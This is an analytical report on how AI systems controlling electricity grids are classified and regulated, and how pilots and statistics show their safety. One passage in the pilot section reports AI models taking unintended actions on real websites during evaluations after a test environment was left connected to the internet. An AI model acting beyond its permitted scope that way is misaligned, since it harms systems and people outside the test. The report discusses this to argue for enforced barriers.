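Speed matters in CIP-002 because a person may have no time to correct a fast system. A more direct treatment of the same concern appears in CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States. They place each AI system on a chart, with the significance of its failure on one axis and its autonomy on the other, which gives four regions:

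| | People decide, with AI's help | AI decides, with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety** | Region 3 | Region 4 |
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety** | Region 1 | Region 2 |

In region 3, staff can check an output before anyone acts on it, so the regulators look for a robust checking process. In region 4, people may not be able to check in time, so either the AI has to work properly or something sturdier has to contain its failure. Developers may have more freedom in region 1. The regulators state that the chart doesn't quantify risk, and the paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance.

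The switching adviser belongs in region 3, but it moves towards region 4 on a stormy night when the engineer has two minutes to decide and five other alarms to handle. The battery controller sits in region 2 when it runs in 200 homes, because it acts alone but can't do much harm. Growth to 200,000 homes running the same software is enough to move it to region 4, where it needs a limiter or equivalent protection, whereas a simple review might be enough in region 2.

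The regulators also give an example of a tool whose reach is easy to underestimate. An AI system studies the maintenance records of a nuclear plant's turbines and recommends skipping some of the work. Less maintenance could make the turbines trip more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor, so the reactor's safety systems would have to operate more often than they should. An assessor who counted only the equipment named in the tool's output would miss the effect on the reactor and could judge the tool harmless. A grid company could make the same mistake with the AI that ranks its repairs.

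### Ranking AI systems by seven yes-or-no questions

A grid company with two hundred AI tools cannot draw up a careful chart for each. A Swiss-led team developed a quicker method and published it in June 2026 in the *International Journal of Electrical Power & Energy Systems*. Heymann, Huang and colleagues, in *AI systems in the energy sector*, ask seven questions about each system:

- Does it use data that comes from people, such as customers' reports?
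- Does it use live data?
- Is the data privacy-sensitive?
- Is the model a black box that experts can't readily interpret?
- Does the model update itself after deployment?
- Is its output part of an automated process?
- Could it cause harm beyond an individual or a local area?

PROMETHEE II, a standard technique for ranking options on several criteria, then compares every pair of systems on every criterion. A system gains when it has a "no" and the other has a "yes", and loses in the opposite case. Its net score is the average of its gains minus its losses, weighted if some criteria matter more, and can range from −1 (riskiest) to +1 (safest).

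Heymann and colleagues tried this on six systems for electricity transmission and related policy. These are the results with equal weights:

| System | "Yes" answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that explains simulated power shortages | 1 | +0.46 |
| European demand forecaster | 2 | +0.29 |
| Language model that helps with connection requests | 3 | +0.11 |
| Tool that checks whether the grid could survive a fault | 5 | −0.23 |
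| Swiss tool that estimates household energy savings | 5 | −0.23 |
| Automatic grid switching | 6 | −0.40 |

The published ranking puts the connection tool second and the forecaster third, apparently because of a misplaced minus sign. The table gives the forecaster a net score of −0.29, but its seven individual scores average +0.29. The six net scores must also add up to zero, and they do so only with the positive figure.

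A bigger problem is that, when every answer is yes or no, PROMETHEE's pairwise comparison ranks systems in the same order as counting the "yes" answers, or adding up their weights if the weights differ. Each "yes" lowers a system's net score by the same amount, about 0.17 in this case. Heymann and colleagues chose PROMETHEE partly so that good answers on some criteria couldn't fully cancel a bad answer on another, but yes-or-no scoring removes that protection. As a result, a tool that estimates energy savings, which they judge would cause no direct harm, ties with one that operators use to check whether the grid can survive the next fault.

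To test whether the ranking depended on the weights, the team asked six people from energy companies and energy policy to sort cards listing the criteria by importance. Five of the six gave the most weight to harm beyond the local area. The team then recalculated the ranking many times, each time drawing a random weight for each criterion between its lowest and highest values. Automatic switching came last in every run, and the shortage tool came first in almost all. The connection tool and the forecaster often swapped second and third place.

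The result for automatic switching is less impressive than it sounds. It has every "yes" that four of the other systems have, and at least one more, so it would score higher than those four under any positive weights. Only the connection tool has a "yes" that automatic switching lacks, for using data from people. Within the team's ranges, that criterion could never outweigh the four on which automatic switching has a "yes" and the connection tool doesn't. The simulation varied the weights but not the answers, and an assessor who changed one answer could move a system further than most changes of weight would.

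Only one of the seven questions concerns reach, and it would treat a system that affects 20,000 customers much like one that affects 20 million. Heymann and colleagues suggest replacing some of the yes-or-no answers with grades from 1 to 5, which would help. Still, they calculate that Switzerland's 600 or so electricity companies could have 3,000 to 6,000 AI systems between them. A regulator with that many systems to oversee needs a quick way to decide which to look at first. Seven questions are good enough for that, as long as nobody treats the resulting ranking as a risk assessment.

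### Many small deployments that are identical

All these measures work best on one large system and worst on many small systems that run the same software, where each site looks too minor to warrant attention.

In a hypothetical deployment, each of 100 sites has 12 MW of batteries and its own copy of an AI controller, which fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, it is practically impossible for all 100 controllers to fail on the same day, since the chance is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Ten or more would fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years.

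Now suppose that 5% of each controller's failures come from something they share, such as a corrupted weather feed, and that a shared failure always hits every site. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing all 100 sites on a given day is then:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

That is once in 2,000 days, or about every five and a half years. The result depends heavily on the shared fraction:

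| Share of failures with a common cause | All 100 sites fail about once in |
|---|---|
| 0% | never, in practice |
| 1% | 10,000 days (27 years) |
| 5% | 2,000 days (5.5 years) |
| 50% | 200 days |
| 100% | 100 days |

The company would get little warning from its ordinary records. An average of one site a day fails whether the failures are shared or not, and if 5% of each site's failures are shared, there is about a five-in-six chance of going a year without a common failure. Adding sites makes a common failure bigger but no more frequent. The grid loses 1,200 MW at once with 100 sites and 2,400 MW with 200.

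Nobody has a reliable figure for the shared fraction in AI systems, and the 5% here is only an illustration. There are reasons to expect it to be higher than for pumps or valves, which mostly wear out independently. Identical copies of a model give the same wrong answer to the same input, and neighbouring sites often receive nearly the same input because they share the weather, the market price and the grid's frequency. The three nuclear regulators also warn of this danger when several reactor sites use the same AI system, and they point to the traditional defences, which include diversity (doing the job in different ways) and keeping systems separate. The model above is also crude, since a real shared fault might stop 30 sites and leave 70 running.

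Under the N-1 rule, software that controls ten thousand batteries should count as one component if a single fault can stop them all. The operator should then plan for losing their combined megawatts at once. A supplier can cause such a fault by sending every site a bad update on the same night.

### The Blue Cut fire

Solar power provides a real example, though it did not involve AI. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire burned beneath transmission lines in the mountains of southern California. *Recent Bulk Power System Disturbances Involving Solar PV*, from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports 13 faults on 500-kilovolt lines that day and two on 287-kilovolt lines. Protection equipment cleared them normally, but after one of the faults, solar farms over a wide area cut their output by about 1,200 MW, roughly what a large nuclear reactor produces.

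The cause lay in the inverters, the electronic devices that turn a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current. A fault distorts the voltage for a fraction of a second. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* explains that some inverters took near-instant readings of frequency from the distorted signal, got a false result and stopped. Others were set to stop whenever voltage strayed more than 10% from normal. Each response looks reasonable as a way to protect equipment at a single solar farm, but the trouble came from so many farms responding alike within moments.

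NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) reports data on 26 solar developments whose inverters came from ten manufacturers but reacted in the same way. One manufacturer's faulty product therefore cannot explain what happened. An operator that buys AI from three suppliers may likewise have less protection than it thinks, particularly if all three trained their models on similar data or built them on the same underlying model.

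The problem also proved very hard to fix. pv magazine USA's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022) describes a West Texas fault that took out 1,178 MW of solar power up to 200 miles away, and a series of events in 2021 that affected more than 100 large Californian solar plants. It happened again in Utah in April 2023, according to NERC's *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*. NERC's rule on how inverters must ride through such disturbances had a start date of 1 October 2026, ten years after the fire. ReliabilityFirst reported in August that owners were struggling to comply because changing the settings often required the manufacturer, and the manufacturers had backlogs, so shared dependence can delay a repair as well as cause a failure.

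The Blue Cut incident shows that a site-by-site review can pass every site and miss the risk of sites failing together, though it doesn't show how often AI systems would fail this way. It may have been relatively easy to diagnose, since engineers could look up an inverter's settings and see why it had stopped. Finding a shared weakness in a neural network could take much longer.

### Splitting a deployment to stay below a threshold

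Any rule with a threshold gives companies a reason to stay just under it, and this is well documented for CIP-002. The owner of a power station above 1,500 MW divides its control systems so that no single one can disrupt that much generation within 15 minutes, which keeps them out of the medium category. Engineers call this a "unit split". If rules for AI used the same kind of threshold, a company with 2,000 MW of batteries might divide them among four subsidiaries with 500 MW each.

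Some splitting is good for the grid, though. Alrich (2015), who blogs about the CIP standards, argues that a fully divided power station poses the same risk as several small stations on one site. Dividing the station reduces the most capacity that can fail at once. On this view, the threshold has worked because it has encouraged the owner to remove a common cause of failure. Splitting is not an easy option either. *Thoughts on NERC CIP v5 Unit Splits* (2012) warns owners that they are replacing an expensive but predictable compliance process with an open-ended analysis of whether their systems are separate.

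The four battery subsidiaries would deserve no such credit if they all ran the same model from the same supplier, because separate ownership would not remove the common cause of failure. The rule should therefore add up every site that one fault could affect, whoever owns it. CIP-002 does this within a power station by looking for systems that the units share, but its power-station test does not extend beyond the plant. At Blue Cut, the same behaviour occurred at 26 developments.

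Adding up megawatts by common cause requires information that no single operator has. A local network company may not know that the firms controlling batteries in its area all license the same forecasting model. Suppliers know who their customers are, so a regulator could require them to report the total megawatts that depend on each model or data feed. But suppliers might not know every customer's megawatts, and it would be hard to decide which dependencies to count, because almost every system on the grid depends on a weather forecast. A workable rule would probably have to cover only dependencies that can trigger action at many sites before staff can respond.

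Regulators can also reduce the incentive to split by raising requirements in steps, so that a company at 1,499 MW still has most of the duties of one at 1,500 MW. CIP-002-8 has a small safeguard of this sort for transmission control centres. A company can leave a self-contained local network out of its points total only if the full total is below 12,000, so large control areas cannot use the exemption. Companies must review their categories at least every 15 months. That may be often enough for power stations, which take years to build, but a popular battery scheme could double in size between reviews. For AI that spreads by download, it would make more sense to remeasure whenever the megawatts under common control grow by a fixed amount, such as 100 MW.

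## When the law treats an AI system in infrastructure as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, the main binding law on AI in infrastructure, classifies AI mainly by purpose and has no megawatt threshold for systems that help to run a grid. It bans a few uses, places strict duties on a list of "high-risk" ones, and barely regulates most others. A utility may use a high-risk system only after the supplier has met requirements on testing, records and human oversight.

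The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. To apply it, a supplier checks the sector and the company, then whether the system is a safety component, and finally whether its task is minor enough for an exception.

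### The sector and the company

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), electricity supply includes generation, transmission, distribution, storage and market operation. It also includes aggregation, which means running many small sources as one, so a firm that controls home batteries is part of the electricity supply sector. The high-risk entry for electricity supply does not cover safety systems in nuclear energy production.

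The company using the system must also be a "critical entity". National governments choose these companies under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, based on factors such as how many people rely on the company and how large an area it serves. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same AI system falls outside the category when a company without this status uses it. A utility doesn't have to tell suppliers that it is a critical entity, and can instead write compliance with the high-risk rules into the contract.

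### What counts as a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools that deal solely with non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not qualify unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

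The Commission had published its draft guidelines in May, before this change, and they are narrower. They treat an AI system in infrastructure as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity in one of six ways:

- detecting situations that could directly cause physical harm
- detecting maintenance needs that would be dangerous to ignore
- preventing harm, for example by blocking a start-up when something looks abnormal
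- controlling or limiting harm
- reducing the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop
- supervising another system that does any of these jobs

The draft's high-risk category excludes systems that only inform, support or optimise, and those used solely for cybersecurity. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm anyway.

A system that protects nothing but could do great damage if it failed is therefore high-risk under the law but not under the draft, which requires the system to have a protective function. A court might read the law's failure clause narrowly, because the regulation's preamble says lawmakers wanted to stop the category from spreading too far. However, the clause is part of the binding text, unlike the six functions.

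It is also unclear whether a blackout counts as harm. In a traffic example, the draft separates physical harm from a loss of service. That distinction is hard to draw for electricity, because a long power cut can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating.

### The exceptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a supplier remove a listed system from the high-risk category if the system does one of the following:

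- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents
- improves work that a person has already finished
- compares finished decisions with past patterns, without replacing a person's judgement
- does preparatory work, such as indexing or searching

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The supplier decides whether an exception applies, but must document its reasons and register the system. National authorities can overrule the supplier, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

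The European Commission reads the exceptions strictly. Adding a person who approves the output does not change a system's class, because its purpose stays the same. Providing general background information can count as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation about the case at hand cannot. A supplier also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing one system into modules that look harmless, because assessors must judge the modules together. This rules out one version of the splitting that megawatt thresholds encourage.

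McCann FitzGerald expect the exceptions to be of little use in infrastructure. This seems right, because a system that directly protects a grid is hardly doing a minor task. Disputes will usually be about whether the system is a safety component at all.

### What the draft guidelines say about electricity

The European Commission classifies two kinds of AI in the electricity sector as high-risk. One helps protect the physical security of a site, for example through cameras, radar and drone controls. The other detects anomalies while the grid is running and supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown.

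The list of exclusions is longer and includes demand forecasts, cybersecurity monitoring, checks on photographs of newly installed meters, and warnings of likely outages that control-room staff can act on. The draft also excludes a tool that examines anomalies in grid data "so that they are checked by the human operator".

That last tool looks much like the anomaly detector in the high-risk list. The two may differ in timing, since the excluded tool can help improve future operations. But the draft also relies on the operator's check, even though it states elsewhere that human involvement doesn't affect a system's class.

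The draft is also inconsistent about backups. It excludes outage warnings partly because they are only one of several precautions and the grid can run safely without them. Yet it includes a system that detects heavy vehicles on weak bridges, even though it describes that system as an additional safeguard that isn't needed to manage the bridge. Most safety equipment is additional in this sense, so the argument could exclude nearly all of it or none of it.

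The final version may fix these problems. The Commission took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, but apparently had not done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow the guidelines, so a company that departs from them will need good reasons.

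### The postponed dates

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model line, so a supplier that has lawfully put one unit into service by then can keep supplying identical units without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

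### What the supplier and the utility must do

The Act calls the supplier a "provider" and the organisation using the system a "deployer". These are their main duties under Articles 8 to 27, 43 to 49, 72 and 73:

| Subject | Supplier | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions for use |
| Data | Train and test on suitable data | Make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
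| Records | Write technical documentation and build in automatic logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign trained people with the authority to do so |
| Performance | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears dangerous |
| Before use | Run a quality management system, assess compliance and register the product | Tell affected workers and their representatives |
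| Afterwards | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities |

Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

Several duties are lighter for infrastructure. Suppliers register these systems with national authorities instead of in the EU-wide database, which helps keep details of the grid away from attackers. Unlike some users of other high-risk systems, utilities don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and people affected by a decision have no right to an explanation under the Act. Suppliers also assess their own compliance, which is a surprisingly light check for equipment that could black out a region, although it is normal for Annex III, where only some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

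If an AI system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the supplier must report it within two days, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents.

A utility can have the duties of both supplier and user. It is the supplier of any high-risk system it builds for itself, and it takes over the supplier's role if it substantially modifies a high-risk product or gives an ordinary one a high-risk purpose. Grid operators often develop their own forecasting and scheduling tools, so this will be common.

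### The four example systems

NESO is outside the EU, so suppose a European operator with critical status uses the first three systems and a separate firm runs the battery controller.

| System | Main purpose | What failure could do | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure assistant | Help staff find information | Mislead a worker who is making equipment safe | Probably not high-risk, but unclear for safety instructions |
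| Demand forecaster | Buy the right amount of reserve | Leave the grid short if something else also fails | Not high-risk under the draft |
| Switching adviser | Relieve overloaded lines cheaply | Start a chain of line failures | Unclear |
| Battery controller | Trade electricity and balance the grid | Destabilise the grid with no person in between | High-risk under the failure clause, if the firm is a critical entity |

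The European Commission's draft excludes a tool similar to the procedure assistant, an AI that helps people use a technical guide to network maintenance, though this example is in the section on digital infrastructure. But the draft includes a translation tool for transport staff because clear communication contributes to safety. An assistant that tells a worker which switch to lock open contributes to safety at least as directly. If the assistant did count as a safety component, finding the right page of the manual might still pass as preparatory work, but writing instructions for a particular job probably would not. A cautious company could therefore have the assistant show the approved procedure instead of writing its own.

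If the assistant runs on a general-purpose chatbot, the draft may also affect the chatbot's supplier. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed, multi-purpose AI has high-risk purposes unless the supplier clearly and consistently excludes them. A supplier that advertises its chatbot for every industry could find those purposes hard to exclude.

The forecaster is the clearest case, because the draft explicitly excludes demand forecasting from the high-risk category. The Commission also excludes a tool that forecasts imbalances at 15-minute intervals. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and supply, but sees no direct link between the tool and the harm. This is reasonable when staff have hours to correct a forecast, but less convincing when software automatically buys reserve based on the forecast. In that case, someone could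 use the failure clause to challenge the Commission's reasoning.

The switching adviser might or might not count as high-risk. A supplier could market the same software as a way to spend less on turning down wind farms, which is optimisation, or as a way to keep the grid within the N-1 rule, which is protection. It resembles the high-risk tool that supports decisions about load distribution, but also the excluded outage warning that leads staff to switch loads. The preparatory exception would not cover it, because it recommends a specific action. An operator would be wise to plan for the high-risk duties, especially if engineers will have only minutes to check each recommendation.

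Under the draft, the battery controller's commercial purpose would count against classifying it as high-risk. The failure clause would favour a high-risk classification if a bad command could damage equipment or cause a dangerous blackout. A built-in limiter might change the answer, since assessors should consider that kind of backup. The controller may also profile people if it predicts when each household will be at home, which would rule out every exception for minor tasks. These points matter only if the government has named the firm as a critical entity. The controller of a young company with 50,000 batteries could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though it is the most worrying of the four.

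### Purpose without scale

A utility that tests a controller in 200 village homes may face the same duties as one that runs it in 200,000. Complying then costs far more per home for the pilot, which discourages the small trials that would reveal problems cheaply. But adding homes to a system does not by itself require a new compliance assessment, however many more megawatts the controller manages, because the system's purpose and design stay the same.

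Defenders of the Act can reply that a supplier has to classify its product before selling it, when it knows the product's purpose but not how many customers will buy it. A classification that changed with every sale would be hard to apply. A small deployment can also kill someone, and the 200 households deserve a properly tested product.

The law also takes scale into account indirectly. Governments consider the number of users when they choose critical entities, and the Commission must consider how many people a use could affect before adding it to Annex III. Article 14 also requires human oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so an operator can meet this duty with less effort in a village.

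These replies justify using purpose to decide which duties apply, but not ignoring the system's growth afterwards. Critical status depends on the company, not the AI system, so the high-risk category covers a national operator's tiny trial but not a large rollout by an undesignated firm. Flexible duties help only if somebody reassesses the system as it spreads. Lawmakers can also take reach into account, as the European Union did in the same July amendments when it gave its AI Office power over AI in very large online platforms, partly because of their "reach".

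The exemption for older systems makes the problem worse. A supplier that puts a controller into normal service in one village in November 2027 could later supply the identical controller to a whole country without taking on the new duties. A formal trial under the Act's testing rules would not count as putting it into service. The supplier would lose the exemption if it significantly changed the design, so it has a reason to leave a flawed design alone. A review triggered by growth in a system's use would reduce both problems without changing the system's legal category.

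### Britain's focus on outcomes

Britain has no general AI law with a high-risk list. Ofgem updated its AI guidance in May 2026 with a section on explaining AI used in grid management, but it only encourages companies to adopt the guidance as good practice. The binding rules mostly concern results. Companies must reduce safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and network licences require them to plan and run the grid to set security standards. Local networks also gain or lose money depending on how often and for how long their customers lose power.

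After a lightning strike on 9 August 2019, the Hornsea One wind farm and the Little Barford gas plant both lost output, and automatic protection disconnected more than a million customers. Hornsea's control system had become unstable. The owners of the two plants each agreed to pay £4.5 million, without anyone first having to decide the control software's legal category.

Outcome rules let engineers choose their own methods and cover new technology from the day a company installs it. But the payments came after the blackout and were small compared with the damage a worse blackout could do. The safety duty applies before any harm occurs, but it doesn't cover the wider economic cost.

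### North American rules for the operator

Reliability standards in North America bind the companies that run the main grid, whatever tools they use. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must ensure that a person or a tool assesses the state of its grid at least every 30 minutes. If the operator follows an AI switching adviser's recommendation and this pushes a line past its limit for too long, the operator is responsible, just as it would be if an engineer had made the mistake alone. Penalties in the United States can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

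These standards are stricter than a pure outcome rule because they require precautions before anything fails. The cybersecurity standards also become more demanding as megawatts and voltage increase. Both avoid the EU's dispute over whether a system that gives advice counts as a safety component. Their weakness is that they regulate the operator and not the AI supplier, which may be the only company able to find a flaw in the model.

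### Montana's act on AI-controlled infrastructure

Montana's Right to Compute Act, SB 212, was much stricter when it was introduced. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212) was introduced to the Montana Senate*, the January 2025 bill required private operators to be able to shut down AI that managed critical infrastructure and return to human control. They also had to maintain a fallback and review their risk policy every year.

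Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before Montana's governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that only the duty to have a risk management policy remained. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the act under its old title, "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

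The remaining duty is light. According to PRIA's *Montana SB 212*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, the operator must write a reasonable plan after deployment and consider a recognised framework, such as one from the US standards agency NIST or the international body ISO. A plan that meets federal requirements also satisfies the act. The timing is a serious flaw for a battery controller, which could issue a bad command on its first day. The deleted requirement, that operators be able to return the system to human control, would have done more for safety because they would have had to keep people and equipment ready to take over.

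### Category or outcome

Rules based on outcomes work best when failures are frequent and easy to measure. A regulator can check a demand forecaster's record and penalise a company whose errors raise costs, without reading the supplier's documentation. The EU's decision to leave forecasting out of the high-risk category does little harm where such checks exist.

A system's good record is weak evidence about rare, severe failures, and the company responsible may be unable to pay for the damage. These are reasons to require safeguards in advance, as the EU does. However, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on how it is described, and suppliers have an interest in describing their products as optimisation. Operators' duties to keep the grid within its limits apply however a product is described, so the two kinds of rule work better together than alone.

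The battery controller could still fall outside most of them. It may belong to a firm that is not a critical entity in Europe and is too far from the main grid for North American standards to apply. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed a more direct test. It would place security duties on firms that remotely control at least 300 MW of customers' appliances. Those duties concern cyber-attacks and disruption to computer systems, so meeting them would not by itself show that the controller makes safe decisions.

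## What a pilot can show and which safeguards it still needs

To find out whether a battery controller makes safe decisions, an operator will usually try it on a small part of the grid first. A pilot is a live or near-live trial, limited in place, duration and authority, that helps an operator decide whether to go further. Some organisations apply lighter rules to pilots than to finished systems because a small trial seems unlikely to do much harm. That reasoning holds only if someone enforces the limits, and even an error-free pilot is weaker evidence of safety than most people would expect.

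### How a pilot differs from other tests

People use the word "pilot" for several activities that produce different kinds of evidence:

| Activity | What the AI works on | Does anyone act on its output? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A mock-up or sample data | No | After the demonstration |
| Simulation | A computer model of the grid | No | When the planned tests are complete |
| Shadow mode | Live data | No | When staff have enough comparisons |
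| Pilot | Live or near-live data | Usually, within limits | On a set date, with a decision |
| Small permanent deployment | Live data | Yes | No set date |

NESO's *AI First design discovery and prototyping* (2025) describes a three-month project in which NESO's staff worked through clickable mock-ups of AI tools for the control room and for long-term planning. The project's two success criteria were useful insights and an effective demonstration, and neither involved accuracy. This is reasonable for a design exercise, and NESO learned that people trust such tools more when they can trace an output to its source. But a mock-up provides no evidence of how often the finished tool's advice would be wrong.

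Shadow mode provides such evidence at almost no risk, but it cannot show how engineers will treat the advice once they are allowed to follow it, or how the grid will respond. For example, a battery controller's commands are not carried out in shadow mode, so they do not change the grid's frequency, and staff could miss a tendency to overcorrect.

A small permanent deployment can look like a pilot. If a controller runs in 200 homes with no end date and no question that running it is meant to answer, the operator has deployed it. If it were still treated as a pilot, lighter rules that seemed tolerable for three months would apply for years.

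A regulatory sandbox is an arrangement with a regulator within which a company can run a pilot, unlike a technical sandbox, which is a test environment with no connection to live equipment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Authorized AI Pilots* lists agreements that change how certain rules apply to one company for a limited time and leave the rest of the law in place. Under one agreement, signed in October 2026, a physical therapist will approve every exercise plan that an AI system drafts. The company wants to find out whether the lowest-risk plans could later go out with only spot checks. Grid operators could copy this design by having an engineer approve every switching recommendation an AI system makes and counting the corrections.

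### Four reasons for lighter rules

The case for lighter rules is that a pilot exposes few people to harm, staff watch it closely and can easily reverse it, and the operator learns things it could not learn any other way. If all this is true, a full assessment could cost more than the harm it prevents.

The claim about exposure is the most important of these and the easiest to get wrong. A short trial reduces the chance of an accident but not its size. If a system has a 1% chance each month of issuing a dangerous command, running it for one month instead of twelve cuts the chance of at least one such command from about 11% to 1%. But even in a four-week trial in one control room, if the software has live access to switching, a wrong command on the first morning could overload the remaining lines and black out a region.

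A pilot is therefore low-risk only if the operator restricts what the system can do and enforces the restriction with more than a written rule. A data link that can physically carry information only from the grid to the AI will stop the AI from opening a breaker, whatever the software does. Staff also need to test the barrier. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations. Less than three months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had described how a misunderstanding with a testing partner left an evaluation environment connected to the internet.

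Engineers can plausibly pay close attention at first, when the project team is in the room, but this is harder to sustain on a night shift, when they have another screen to watch as well as the usual alarms. Organisations may also lack the staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports this view from an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. The department doesn't run a power grid, but a utility with unfilled engineering posts could have the same problem.

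Closer attention during a pilot also distorts its results. If specialists catch nine in ten of the AI's errors during the pilot and ordinary shift staff later catch only half, five times as many errors will get through even if the software stays the same. The operator can reduce this distortion by having ordinary staff use the system during the pilot while specialists check every output separately and step in only when necessary.

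The strongest argument for a pilot is usually that it is easy to reverse. The old method is still running and people still remember how to use it, so the operator can drop the AI tool the same day. But switching off the software does not undo an electrocution, and a pilot that controls 200 home batteries needs a safe setting for them to return to when the controller stops.

How much an operator learns from a pilot depends on how often the events of interest occur. A 90-day pilot of the demand forecaster produces 4,320 half-hourly forecasts, which is plenty for measuring its ordinary accuracy. The switching adviser's serious errors should be rare, so a pilot of the same length would reveal much less about how often they occur.

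### What 900 faultless recommendations prove

If the switching adviser makes ten recommendations a day for 90 days and reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them, its true error rate could still be well above zero. A system that makes an average of one mistake in every 1,000 recommendations has a 41% chance of making 900 without a mistake.

To find the highest error rate that remains plausible, let *p* be the chance that any one recommendation is wrong. The chance that *n* independent recommendations are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any error rate that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies:

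(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this shortcut for the 95% upper bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a procedure, for samples of more than 30 patients.

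With 900 faultless recommendations, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/900, or 0.33%. At full scale, the adviser might make 400 recommendations a day, or 146,000 a year. The pilot's result is therefore consistent with anywhere from zero to about 490 errors a year.

Extending the pilot strengthens the evidence only slowly. To show with the same confidence that the full system would average no more than one error a year, the operator would need 438,000 recommendations without an error, which would take 120 years at ten a day. A single error during the original pilot would raise the bound on the error rate to about 0.53%, or 770 errors a year.

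Most of those 490 errors would not cause a blackout. Engineers would catch some, and others would only waste money. The figure is also an upper limit, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three as a way to compare risks, because combining several such limits compounds their pessimism. For example, multiplying the highest plausible rate of AI errors by the highest plausible rate at which engineers miss them gives a result more pessimistic than either figure alone.

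Alternatively, the analyst can use Bayesian statistics, starting with a range of error rates that seem plausible from earlier evidence and adjusting it in light of the pilot. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for this method because "it is better to be candid than conservative". The starting range strongly affects the estimate, even when the analyst tries to assume nothing. For the same 900 recommendations, two standard ways of representing ignorance give best estimates of about 160 and 80 errors a year.

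A Bayesian estimate is more useful for predicting what errors will cost in a typical year. An operator deciding whether to trust the adviser with a whole region also needs to know how high the error rate could be, and for that the upper bound is more useful. Earlier evidence could justify a lower figure, but for a new AI system much of that evidence may come from the supplier.

### Why even the upper bound can be too low

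O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, says the rule of three works only when events are independent, there are two possible outcomes and the probability is constant. On a power grid, events are rarely independent and their probability is rarely constant.

A day's ten recommendations may all concern the same planned outage in the same weather. If they are right or wrong together, the pilot has produced 90 independent results instead of 900. The bound is then 3.3% of days, or about 12 bad days a year.

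The chance of an error also changes with conditions. Suppose the pilot took place in a calm summer, but 2% of recommendations at full scale, or 2,920 a year, come during storms that cause several faults at once. If half of those were wrong, the adviser would make 1,460 errors a year in storms alone, three times the supposed maximum. The pilot's 900 recommendations put no limit on this number because none came during a storm.

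Operators tend to pick pilot sites with good sensors, tidy records and a manager who wants the project to succeed, and to ask for volunteers who like new software. This makes sense for safety, since nobody should try an unproven system at the hardest site first. But the results then show only how the system performs under favourable conditions. A procedure assistant that does well at a substation built in 2015 may fail at one built in 1965 with half its records missing.

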